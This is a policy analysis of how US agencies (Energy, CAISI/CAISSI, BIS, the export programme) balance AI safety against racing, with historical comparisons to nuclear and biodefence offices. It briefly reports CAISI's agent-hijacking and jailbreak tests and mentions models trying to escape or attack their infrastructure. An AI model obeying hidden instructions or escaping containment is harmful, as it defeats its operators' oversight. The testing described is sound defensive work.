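The testers get an A for tasking because of their work with Anthropic, but that evidence dates from 2025 and needs updating. The computing facilities are easier to work with than their scores suggest, because a safety researcher can apply for time on Aurora, or buy it on Lux, without advising anyone on how to speed up AI.

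### Should the department host frontier AI?

Some people want the government to provide secure sites where companies could develop their most powerful models. The department already offers land for private AI data centres, and in July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A secure site would also have vetted staff, classified warnings about spies and perhaps no internet connection.

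The argument for such sites starts with the risk of theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and concluded that AI companies face threats from states that are too great for any company to handle alone. It ranked joint investment by government and developers sixth among its top priorities. Several of the writers work for companies that sell AI security. The paper discloses this interest, and RAND asked its reviewers to watch for it. The paper does not call for development at Energy Department sites, but the weapons laboratories have guarded land, staff with security clearances and long experience with foreign spies.

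Better security would help safety as well as America's lead. A developer that expects a rival to steal its model within weeks gains little by slowing down to test the model. An isolated site might also help contain a model that tried to escape. Gekker and colleagues rank research on AI systems attacking the infrastructure they run on among the most cost-effective priorities.

However, a secure training site protects a model only while it stays there. A company that sells a model to millions of people has to run it in many data centres, and spies could steal the copy in any of them. Hosting therefore makes most sense for models too dangerous to release, or for the months before release. Even then, fences and clearances can fail, as they did with the spies inside the Manhattan Project.

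The drawbacks depend on what the department gets in return. As a landlord that enforced security rules, it would have some of the powers of a gatekeeper. If it took part of the computing power as rent, it would become a much larger operator, with a reason to fill the machines and ask for more. It would also have to judge the safety of projects it was promoting, as its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did with nuclear power. Moving America's most powerful AI onto the grounds of its nuclear weapons complex would make any claim of peaceful intent harder for Beijing to believe.

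The department could gain authority over dangerous models without hosting them. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have it run a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that deployed a model without complying. This would apply the laboratories' expertise to every leading developer, not just those that rented a site. But the programme would be in the same department as Genesis, so it would need its own budget and a chief who did not report to Gil.

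If hosting goes ahead anyway, the terms of the lease will matter more than the site's physical security. A safety group could reasonably support a lease that let an official outside Genesis stop a training run, reserved a fixed share of computing time for safety research and offered the same terms to every developer. Without such terms, the site would mainly give one company cheaper land, faster permits and government guards.

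## Applying the tests to the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's main job is to help American business, and its AI offices do this to different degrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, and the International Trade Administration helps companies sell as much AI abroad as they can.

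### A testing centre with three names

The department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his main order on AI. The institute studied the risks of advanced models and wrote guidance on reducing them. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute and its British counterpart still published their results for one model from each company in late 2024.

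Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. CIO Dive quoted him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

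The 2025 mission statement supports both readings of the centre, as a defensive agency and as one that speeds up the AI race. The centre was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in foreign models. It was also to assess the state of international competition in AI, resist foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties stayed almost the same when the centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The current version, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mostly replaces "AI" with "SI".

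Testing for dangerous abilities is a defensive mission, and none of the centre's duties requires it to build or deploy AI. So the 2025 change affected how the centre's success is measured more than what it is assigned to do. Since then, its leaders have been partly accountable for an American lead in standards, which they were not in 2024.

Loss of control is a more worrying omission. The phrase "such as" leaves room for tests of whether a model deceives or resists its developers, but the statement doesn't list them. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across federal policy, from aligning AI with human values to protecting it from outside threats.

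### What the centre found in Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

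The hijacking and jailbreak tests are a product security assessment, since a company choosing a model needs to know both results. The comparison of abilities could have served the same purpose, but Lutnick used it as a pacing benchmark by presenting it as evidence that America was ahead.

The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, is more careful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own rented servers. They first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. For the tests of ability, they used versions of the American models without the companies' outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals would not drag down the scores. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

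| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software, private test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
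| Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test but by 36 on PortBench, the private one. The tests measure different skills, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and nobody outside the centre has seen PortBench. An official who read only the public scores might conclude that China had almost caught up. This is the best argument for a government tester with its own benchmarks.

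CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download) when it was released. It matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability, and one from four months earlier in hacking ability.

The safety results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI warns that people who run the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

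Most of this is product security assessment. The hacking results also serve as a threat assessment, because criminals can use the same download. The assessment charts the best American and Chinese models over time, but it doesn't use the gap between them to argue for building faster. The testers would respond to a much stronger Chinese model by testing it.

### How the centre stopped publishing

The centre's position seemed to be getting stronger in May 2026, when it added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) quotes a software industry group that called the centre the "right institutional home" for this work.

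Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, left the Commerce Department with only a consulting role in judging models. Even that role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the order with a May draft.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given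 a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold a working exploit or a list of the questions that defeat a safeguard, but a poor reason to withhold scores. CAISI's own GLM-5.2 assessment lists Mythos Preview's results on hacking tests, and a reader can't use those numbers to break into a system.

NIST released that assessment, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July, more than a month after the Journal's report, so the halt was not total. But it covered a Chinese model. If the centre keeps publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, its reports will look more and more like advertising, even if every number is right.

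Some of the centre's supporters might accept that. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he praises the centre for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and says open findings help American researchers. His support is useful, but it rests partly on the centre's value in a race.

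The new testing framework is secret too. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only companies that might take part would see the details. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

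By November the centre was also losing its independence from the White House. It had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. The request followed the October plan to move three senior officials to that office. A White House official attributed that plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters.

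Supporters of the change argue, plausibly, that a small centre with little influence would gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. But Michael Kratsios, one of the two men the officials would report to, also leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to accelerate AI. Testers who found a problem with an American model would therefore be reporting it to someone responsible for speeding up American AI.

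The centre still contributes to useful work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

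Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer can act on a finding like this. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale is keeping the questions private. Scale has interests of its own, since it sells testing services and Meta, which develops competing models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

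CAISSI keeps its +1 on tasking because its mission statement is intact, and DualChem and the November draft guidance fit it. The grade of the evidence falls from A to B because outsiders can no longer see most of what CAISSI finds in American models, or whether anyone acts on it.

### How a chip licence works

BIS has much more power than CAISSI. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can make a sale illegal unless the seller has a licence. For an AI chip, the process has five steps:

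1. The seller works out whether the rules cover the chip. The main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A B200 scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.
2. The seller checks the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the intended use.
3. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Disagreements go to a series of committees and can reach the president.
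4. BIS approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. It announces in advance whether it will normally approve a type of sale, normally refuse it or decide case by case.
5. After delivery, BIS can check where the chips are. Violators risk fines, prison and a ban on further exports.

BIS can control chips made abroad when the factories use American technology. This includes most of Nvidia's chips, which a Taiwanese company makes. But an American company doesn't need a BIS licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas, so BIS can't limit training in the United States by refusing one.

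### What BIS has done with its power since 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *AI diffusion rule*. It would have divided the world into tiers, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and put some model weights, the files that make up a trained model, under export control. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, leaving companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

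Policy on sales to China changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
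| Terms date from | August 2025 | December 2025 and January 2026 |
| Government's share | 15% of sales revenue | 25%, collected as a tariff |
| Main conditions | Licence | Licence for each approved buyer; outside testing in America; shipments to China at most half of those to American customers; no military use |

The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP. The conditions on its sale are sensible, especially the limit on volume, but the payment gives the licensing agency's superiors a reason to approve sales. Sales of $10 billion would bring the government $2.5 billion, or 250 times CAISI's yearly budget.

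The rules also had loopholes. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any business whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that business is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

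Chinese companies could often also get around the controls by renting time abroad on chips they could not buy. An interim rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The rule treats several sites as one data centre if they work as a unified whole. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

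Twelve million TPP is about 333 B200s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of what was needed to train GPT-4. A Chinese developer could rent that much at each of several unconnected sites, but it would need 21 sites to match the 7,000-chip operator threshold, and connecting them to train one model would probably bring them under the rule.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The public can comment until 19 January, so a safety group with evidence about the threshold still has time to submit it.

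The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is nearly nine times the power of the example cluster of 100,000 B200s in the third test. If the estimate is roughly right, enforcement has been poor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore.

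It is also unclear how much BIS decides for itself. Its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A group that had spent a year explaining data centres to BIS staff might therefore have been advising people who had little say over the rule.

### Export controls on an American model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than to chips. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). About two weeks later Lutnick let some companies and agencies have Mythos, saying that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

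This action stopped a leading American model more abruptly than any other action by the four departments. It came less than two weeks after an executive order that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of models. That limit applied only to the order itself, so the Commerce Department could still use its older powers over exports.

The export controls on Anthropic's latest models may encourage people who want the government to be able to halt a dangerous release, but the way they were imposed is less encouraging. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to concerns about Fable 5. That is a judgement about the company's attitude, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. A published threshold and an independent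 test would make such a decision easier to trust, and CAISSI could supply the test.

The action also divided the administration's allies. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former AI czar, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the race.

### Do chip controls slow the race or feed it?

The safety case for chip controls is that they lengthen America's lead, which could leave more time for precautions, and that they delay when a second country gets the most dangerous abilities.

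But the controls are themselves a move in the race. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, including advanced chips. No level of Chinese progress would be low enough to meet that goal. Controls also show Beijing that it can't rely on foreign suppliers, and they give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

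Richardson's equations show how both effects could occur at once. Take his two countries with reactions of 0.5 and every other term equal to 1, so that each settles at a level of 2. Suppose controls make it 50% harder for China to sustain its buildup, which raises its restraint term from 1 to 1.5. China then settles at 1.2, and America settles at 1.6 because it has less to react to. But if the controls also double China's grievance, both countries return to 2, and years of enforcement would not have slowed the race.

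Nobody has measured these terms, but events provide some evidence. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company released GLM-5.2, which reportedly runs entirely on Huawei chips. The controls did not stop Z.ai from building a strong model or staying in the competition. They may have contributed to its six-month lag, but CAISI's comparison can't separate the effect of chips from the effects of money, talent or data.

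Beijing's behaviour also weakens the claim that selling chips would keep China dependent. When America allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. China had aimed to make its own chips long before the first broad controls in 2022. The controls have probably sped up that effort, but lifting them would not end it.

The rental rule could have the side effect of making a future agreement to limit large training runs harder to verify. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training their models in China and running them abroad. Training runs would then move from foreign data centres, where an American supplier or a friendly government might notice them, to data centres in China that neither can inspect.

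On balance, chip controls seem to gain months rather than years, and they help safety more if somebody uses that time for safety work. BIS has no duty to ensure that American developers do so. A safety group can support tighter enforcement without accepting the goal of an unlimited lead, but it should ask what the government plans to do with the time.

### Selling American AI abroad

The International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, runs the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 to spread American technology and reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's rivals. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must still comply with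 export controls.

The programme has a fielding mission because it exists to get AI deployed for national advantage. It also has a pacing benchmark, since a sale won by a Chinese competitor counts as a loss. It does not run frontier compute or control who else may use it. It probably does more to spread AI than to advance the frontier, though the revenue helps American companies pay for their next chips and models.

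Large exports can also make it possible to train large AI models in new places. In November 2025 the Commerce Department, citing American AI dominance, approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. If one of the companies used all its chips for a single 90-day training run, it could carry out about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, half the total used to train Grok 4. The approvals show how the department's wish to promote sales can influence its licensing decisions.

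The most promising opening for safety is the requirement that packages include security measures. If CAISI wrote a good standard for testing models and the programme made it a condition of support, buyers in many countries would get tested systems. But the programme's staff would have to accept slower sales, and nothing in their orders rewards that. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, shows how people in Washington tend to connect safety with exports. It calls for strengthening CAISI, but presents the whole plan as a way to advance exports and counter foreign competition.

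### The scores and how quickly they age

| Office | Tasking | Measure of success | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | +1 (A) | +1 (B) | 0 (B) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | +1 (A) | 0 (B) | 0 (B) |
| CAISSI, December 2026 | +1 (B) | 0 (B) | 0 (B) |
| BIS | +1 (A) | −1 (B) | +1 (A): exports and data centres abroad |
| American AI Exports Program | −1 (B) | −1 (B) | 0 (B) |

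BIS gets +1 on tasking because the law requires it to keep dangerous technology from foreign militaries and other threats, and it deploys nothing itself. It gets −1 on the second test because the chip controls are meant to secure a US lead over China.

CAISI scores better than its actual condition warrants, because the scale doesn't measure independence. An assessor in May 2026 would have found testing agreements with five leading developers and a record of public reports. By mid-June, the centre reportedly had orders to stop publishing its reviews, and by November its staff were informally answering to the White House. Its mission statement barely changed in that time. BIS has been just as changeable. In 2025, it went from blocking the H20 to promising licences for it in only three months.

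A yearly review is therefore too infrequent for either office. Every score needs a date, and a partner should redo it whenever the head leaves, the staff get a new boss or a regular report doesn't come out.

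## Checking the tests against past cases

Many of the offices scored so far work under orders less than two years old, so there is little conduct to check the scores against. Older offices have a long record, so anyone can score them from the orders they had at the time and then compare the scores with what they did.

The second and third tests need adapting. The Soviet Union replaces China as the rival, and the scarce resource is fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb), warheads or pathogens instead of computing power. Operators make or hold this resource, and gatekeepers control others' use of it. The analogy is imperfect. For instance, better algorithms don't reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, and pathogens, unlike chips, can multiply.

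The tasking test predicts that an office scoring +1 will mostly reduce harm, and that one scoring −1 will choose fielding over safety when the two conflict.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put American nuclear work under an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with the common defence as the "paramount objective". A 1954 law let private companies build reactors. The AEC then had to make weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

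The AEC scores −1 on tasking because its commissioners, who alone could refuse a reactor permit, also had to get reactors built. It scores 0 on the second test because the 1954 law set no target for beating anyone. Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, but a speech counts for less than a statute. The AEC also scores 0 on the third test, because it both held fissile material and licensed others to use it.

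The two civilian jobs came into conflict within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety panel concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commission refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that "we ordinarily would not do" this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

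The pattern continued as the industry grew. According to Walker, the AEC's licensing and inspection work rose by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The agency took money from safety research on existing reactors and spent it on breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was a poor stand-in for a real reactor, but the result was worrying. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and from its overseers in Congress.

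Regulation's share of the money for developing and regulating civilian reactors rose from 3.8% in 1969 to 14.0% in 1974, according to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974). The committee still described the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished", though a scorer who followed the budget might have thought things were improving. Walker is less critical of the regulators, who often imposed strict rules against the industry's wishes.

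The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was only one motive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split, and President Nixon had asked for a separate agency during the oil crisis partly to speed up licensing. Even so, the split has lasted. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how both successors survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

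### Vela

ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA), began the Vela programme in 1959 to work out how to detect nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and underground. Vela scores +1 on tasking because it built no weapons. It also scores +1 on the second test because its work was to detect Soviet explosions, which didn't depend on America being ahead. It controlled no fissile material or warheads, so it scores 0 on the third.

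In 1959 the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were still negotiating a nuclear test ban, and verification was a central problem in the talks (Sandia Lab News, 2023). *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, an article from about 1961, reports that the United States would sign only if an effective control system could police the ban. Better detectors could therefore remove an obstacle to a treaty.

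The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, and the first pair of Vela satellites went up six days later. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. ARPA also oversaw a worldwide network of seismographs for detecting underground explosions, according to DARPA's *Vela*. This work sometimes interfered with the weapons programme. One planning document from the period records that seismic experiments had taken over a tunnel that a weapons laboratory wanted to keep ready for its own tests.

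Vela did not bring about a complete test ban. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and both kept testing underground for more than 25 years. But Vela lasted unusually long for an ARPA programme. It ran for 26 years, according to the Fandom wiki article *Vela (satellite)*, and other military satellites then carried on the work.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

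A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some with allied forces, and a few people began to worry about who could set one off. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a 1958 RAND study by Fred Iklé on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

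The strongest push came from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. The committee took up the idea in 1960 through two consultants from the weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew and John Foster. After inspecting NATO bases, a subcommittee recommended electronic devices to the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, distrusted anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, they concluded in a paper that existing arrangements for custody and control were satisfactory.

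In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might do: stop a disturbed individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably stop disturbed individuals and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Making stolen weapons useless would take further work on weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them.

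Wiesner gave Kennedy five options, ranging from covering a few quick-reaction missiles and bombs for $2.9 million to covering every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those with American forces, for about $23 million. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the largest option and told the AEC to start urgent research on better locks. By March 1963 the project had the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

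For weapons at home, by contrast, officials in August 1963 put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until they had a feasibility study, as the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records. Locks also work only if their users are willing to keep the codes secret, and Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that once the missiles had locks, the Air Force set the codes to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

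The Joint Chiefs score −1 on all three tests because they planned to use the weapons, measured their forces against Soviet ones and led the services that held many of the warheads. They behaved as predicted. The AEC's weapons laboratories score −1 on tasking and on the resource, and 0 on the rival, yet they developed the locks.

One explanation comes from the multitask model, which predicts neglect only when safety and fielding compete. Here the two goals partly helped each other. Locks removed no weapons from the arsenal, and they made Congress more comfortable leaving American weapons near allied troops. A scorer who looked only at the laboratories' orders would have missed this.

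### Nunn–Lugar

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several new countries. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend money on securing and dismantling them. The programme's task was to reduce a danger, so it scores +1 on tasking. It also scores +1 on the second test because the law's purpose was to keep weapons from being lost, stolen or sold, but this score is less clear because destroying a rival's missiles also improves America's relative position. The Pentagon could enter Russian sites only when Russia agreed, so the third score is 0.

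The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives these totals for the programme up to May 2013:

| Weapons or equipment | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
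| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. The totals overstate what the programme achieved alone, because arms treaties already required many of these cuts and Russia might have made some of them without help. A deactivated warhead has been taken out of service but not necessarily taken apart.

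Other departments had related programmes. The Energy Department's weapons agency improved security for stored warheads and nuclear materials, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that the administration asked for about $880 million in its 2013 budget for all such work in the former Soviet Union, including $519.1 million for the Pentagon's programme.

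The programme had many critics. The Congressional Research Service (2009) lists arguments over its priority within the government, Russia's willingness to open its weapons sites, and the president's power to waive conditions set by Congress. Even so, Russia Matters describes consistent support through changes of leadership in both countries. Russia let the original agreement expire in June 2013, and any safety work that depends on a rival's consent can end the same way.

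### Biodefence after 1969

President Nixon abolished America's biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview*. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons for all its members but allowed work on vaccines and other protection. Several American offices did the remaining defensive research, and they can share a score because the same presidential decision and treaty bound them all.

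Biodefence scores +1 on tasking. It also scores +1 on the second test, because a working vaccine is a success whatever the Soviet Union is doing. It scores −1 on the third test, because its laboratories held dangerous pathogens for their own research.

For years, the core of the programme was unclassified medical research. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed secret projects that had begun under President Clinton. To understand the threat, government researchers had copied major steps that a hostile state or a terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. Some officials thought the work tested the limits of the treaty. One of the agencies involved was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also ran Nunn–Lugar.

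RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House described the research as purely defensive. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the United States had complied with the treaty in every instance, according to a transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). Both statements may have been sincere. But the treaty has no inspectors, and *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between forbidden offence and permitted defence. Outsiders had to judge intentions from activities that would look much the same in an offensive programme.

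Brugger found in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the public reaction abroad was muted, though the Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press report that the plans worried Russians. The timing made things worse, because weeks earlier the Bush administration had rejected a protocol to strengthen the treaty. The Times linked the two events because the protocol would have required the United States to disclose whether and where it did defensive germ research. Secrecy about defensive work thus contributed to the rejection of an agreement that could have made such work easier to trust.

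Soviet officials had doubted the defensive label from the beginning. Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the secret Soviet germ weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

The 2001 projects also show that a defensive office may not be able to say clearly which countermeasure it is working on. A threat assessment produces knowledge, which may or may not lead to a vaccine.

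The third test did identify a real danger. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in autumn 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. Biodefence spending grew greatly after the letters, and the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) warned that some of the new experiments appeared to cross the line.

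### Predictions and results

| Office and date of its orders | Tasking | Rival | Resource | Prediction | What it did | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1954 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Promotion beats safety | Approved a reactor despite its experts' doubts; cut safety research | Yes |
| Vela, 1959 | +1 | +1 | 0 | Reduces harm | Made a test ban easier to verify | Yes |
| Joint Chiefs, about 1960 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Resists limits on weapons | Saw no need for locks | Yes |
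| AEC weapons laboratories, about 1960 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Neglects safety | Developed the locks | No |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | +1 | +1 | 0 | Reduces harm | Secured and dismantled weapons | Yes |
| Biodefence, 1969 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Reduces harm without alarming others | Worked on protection, but its secret projects raised doubts about the treaty | Partly |

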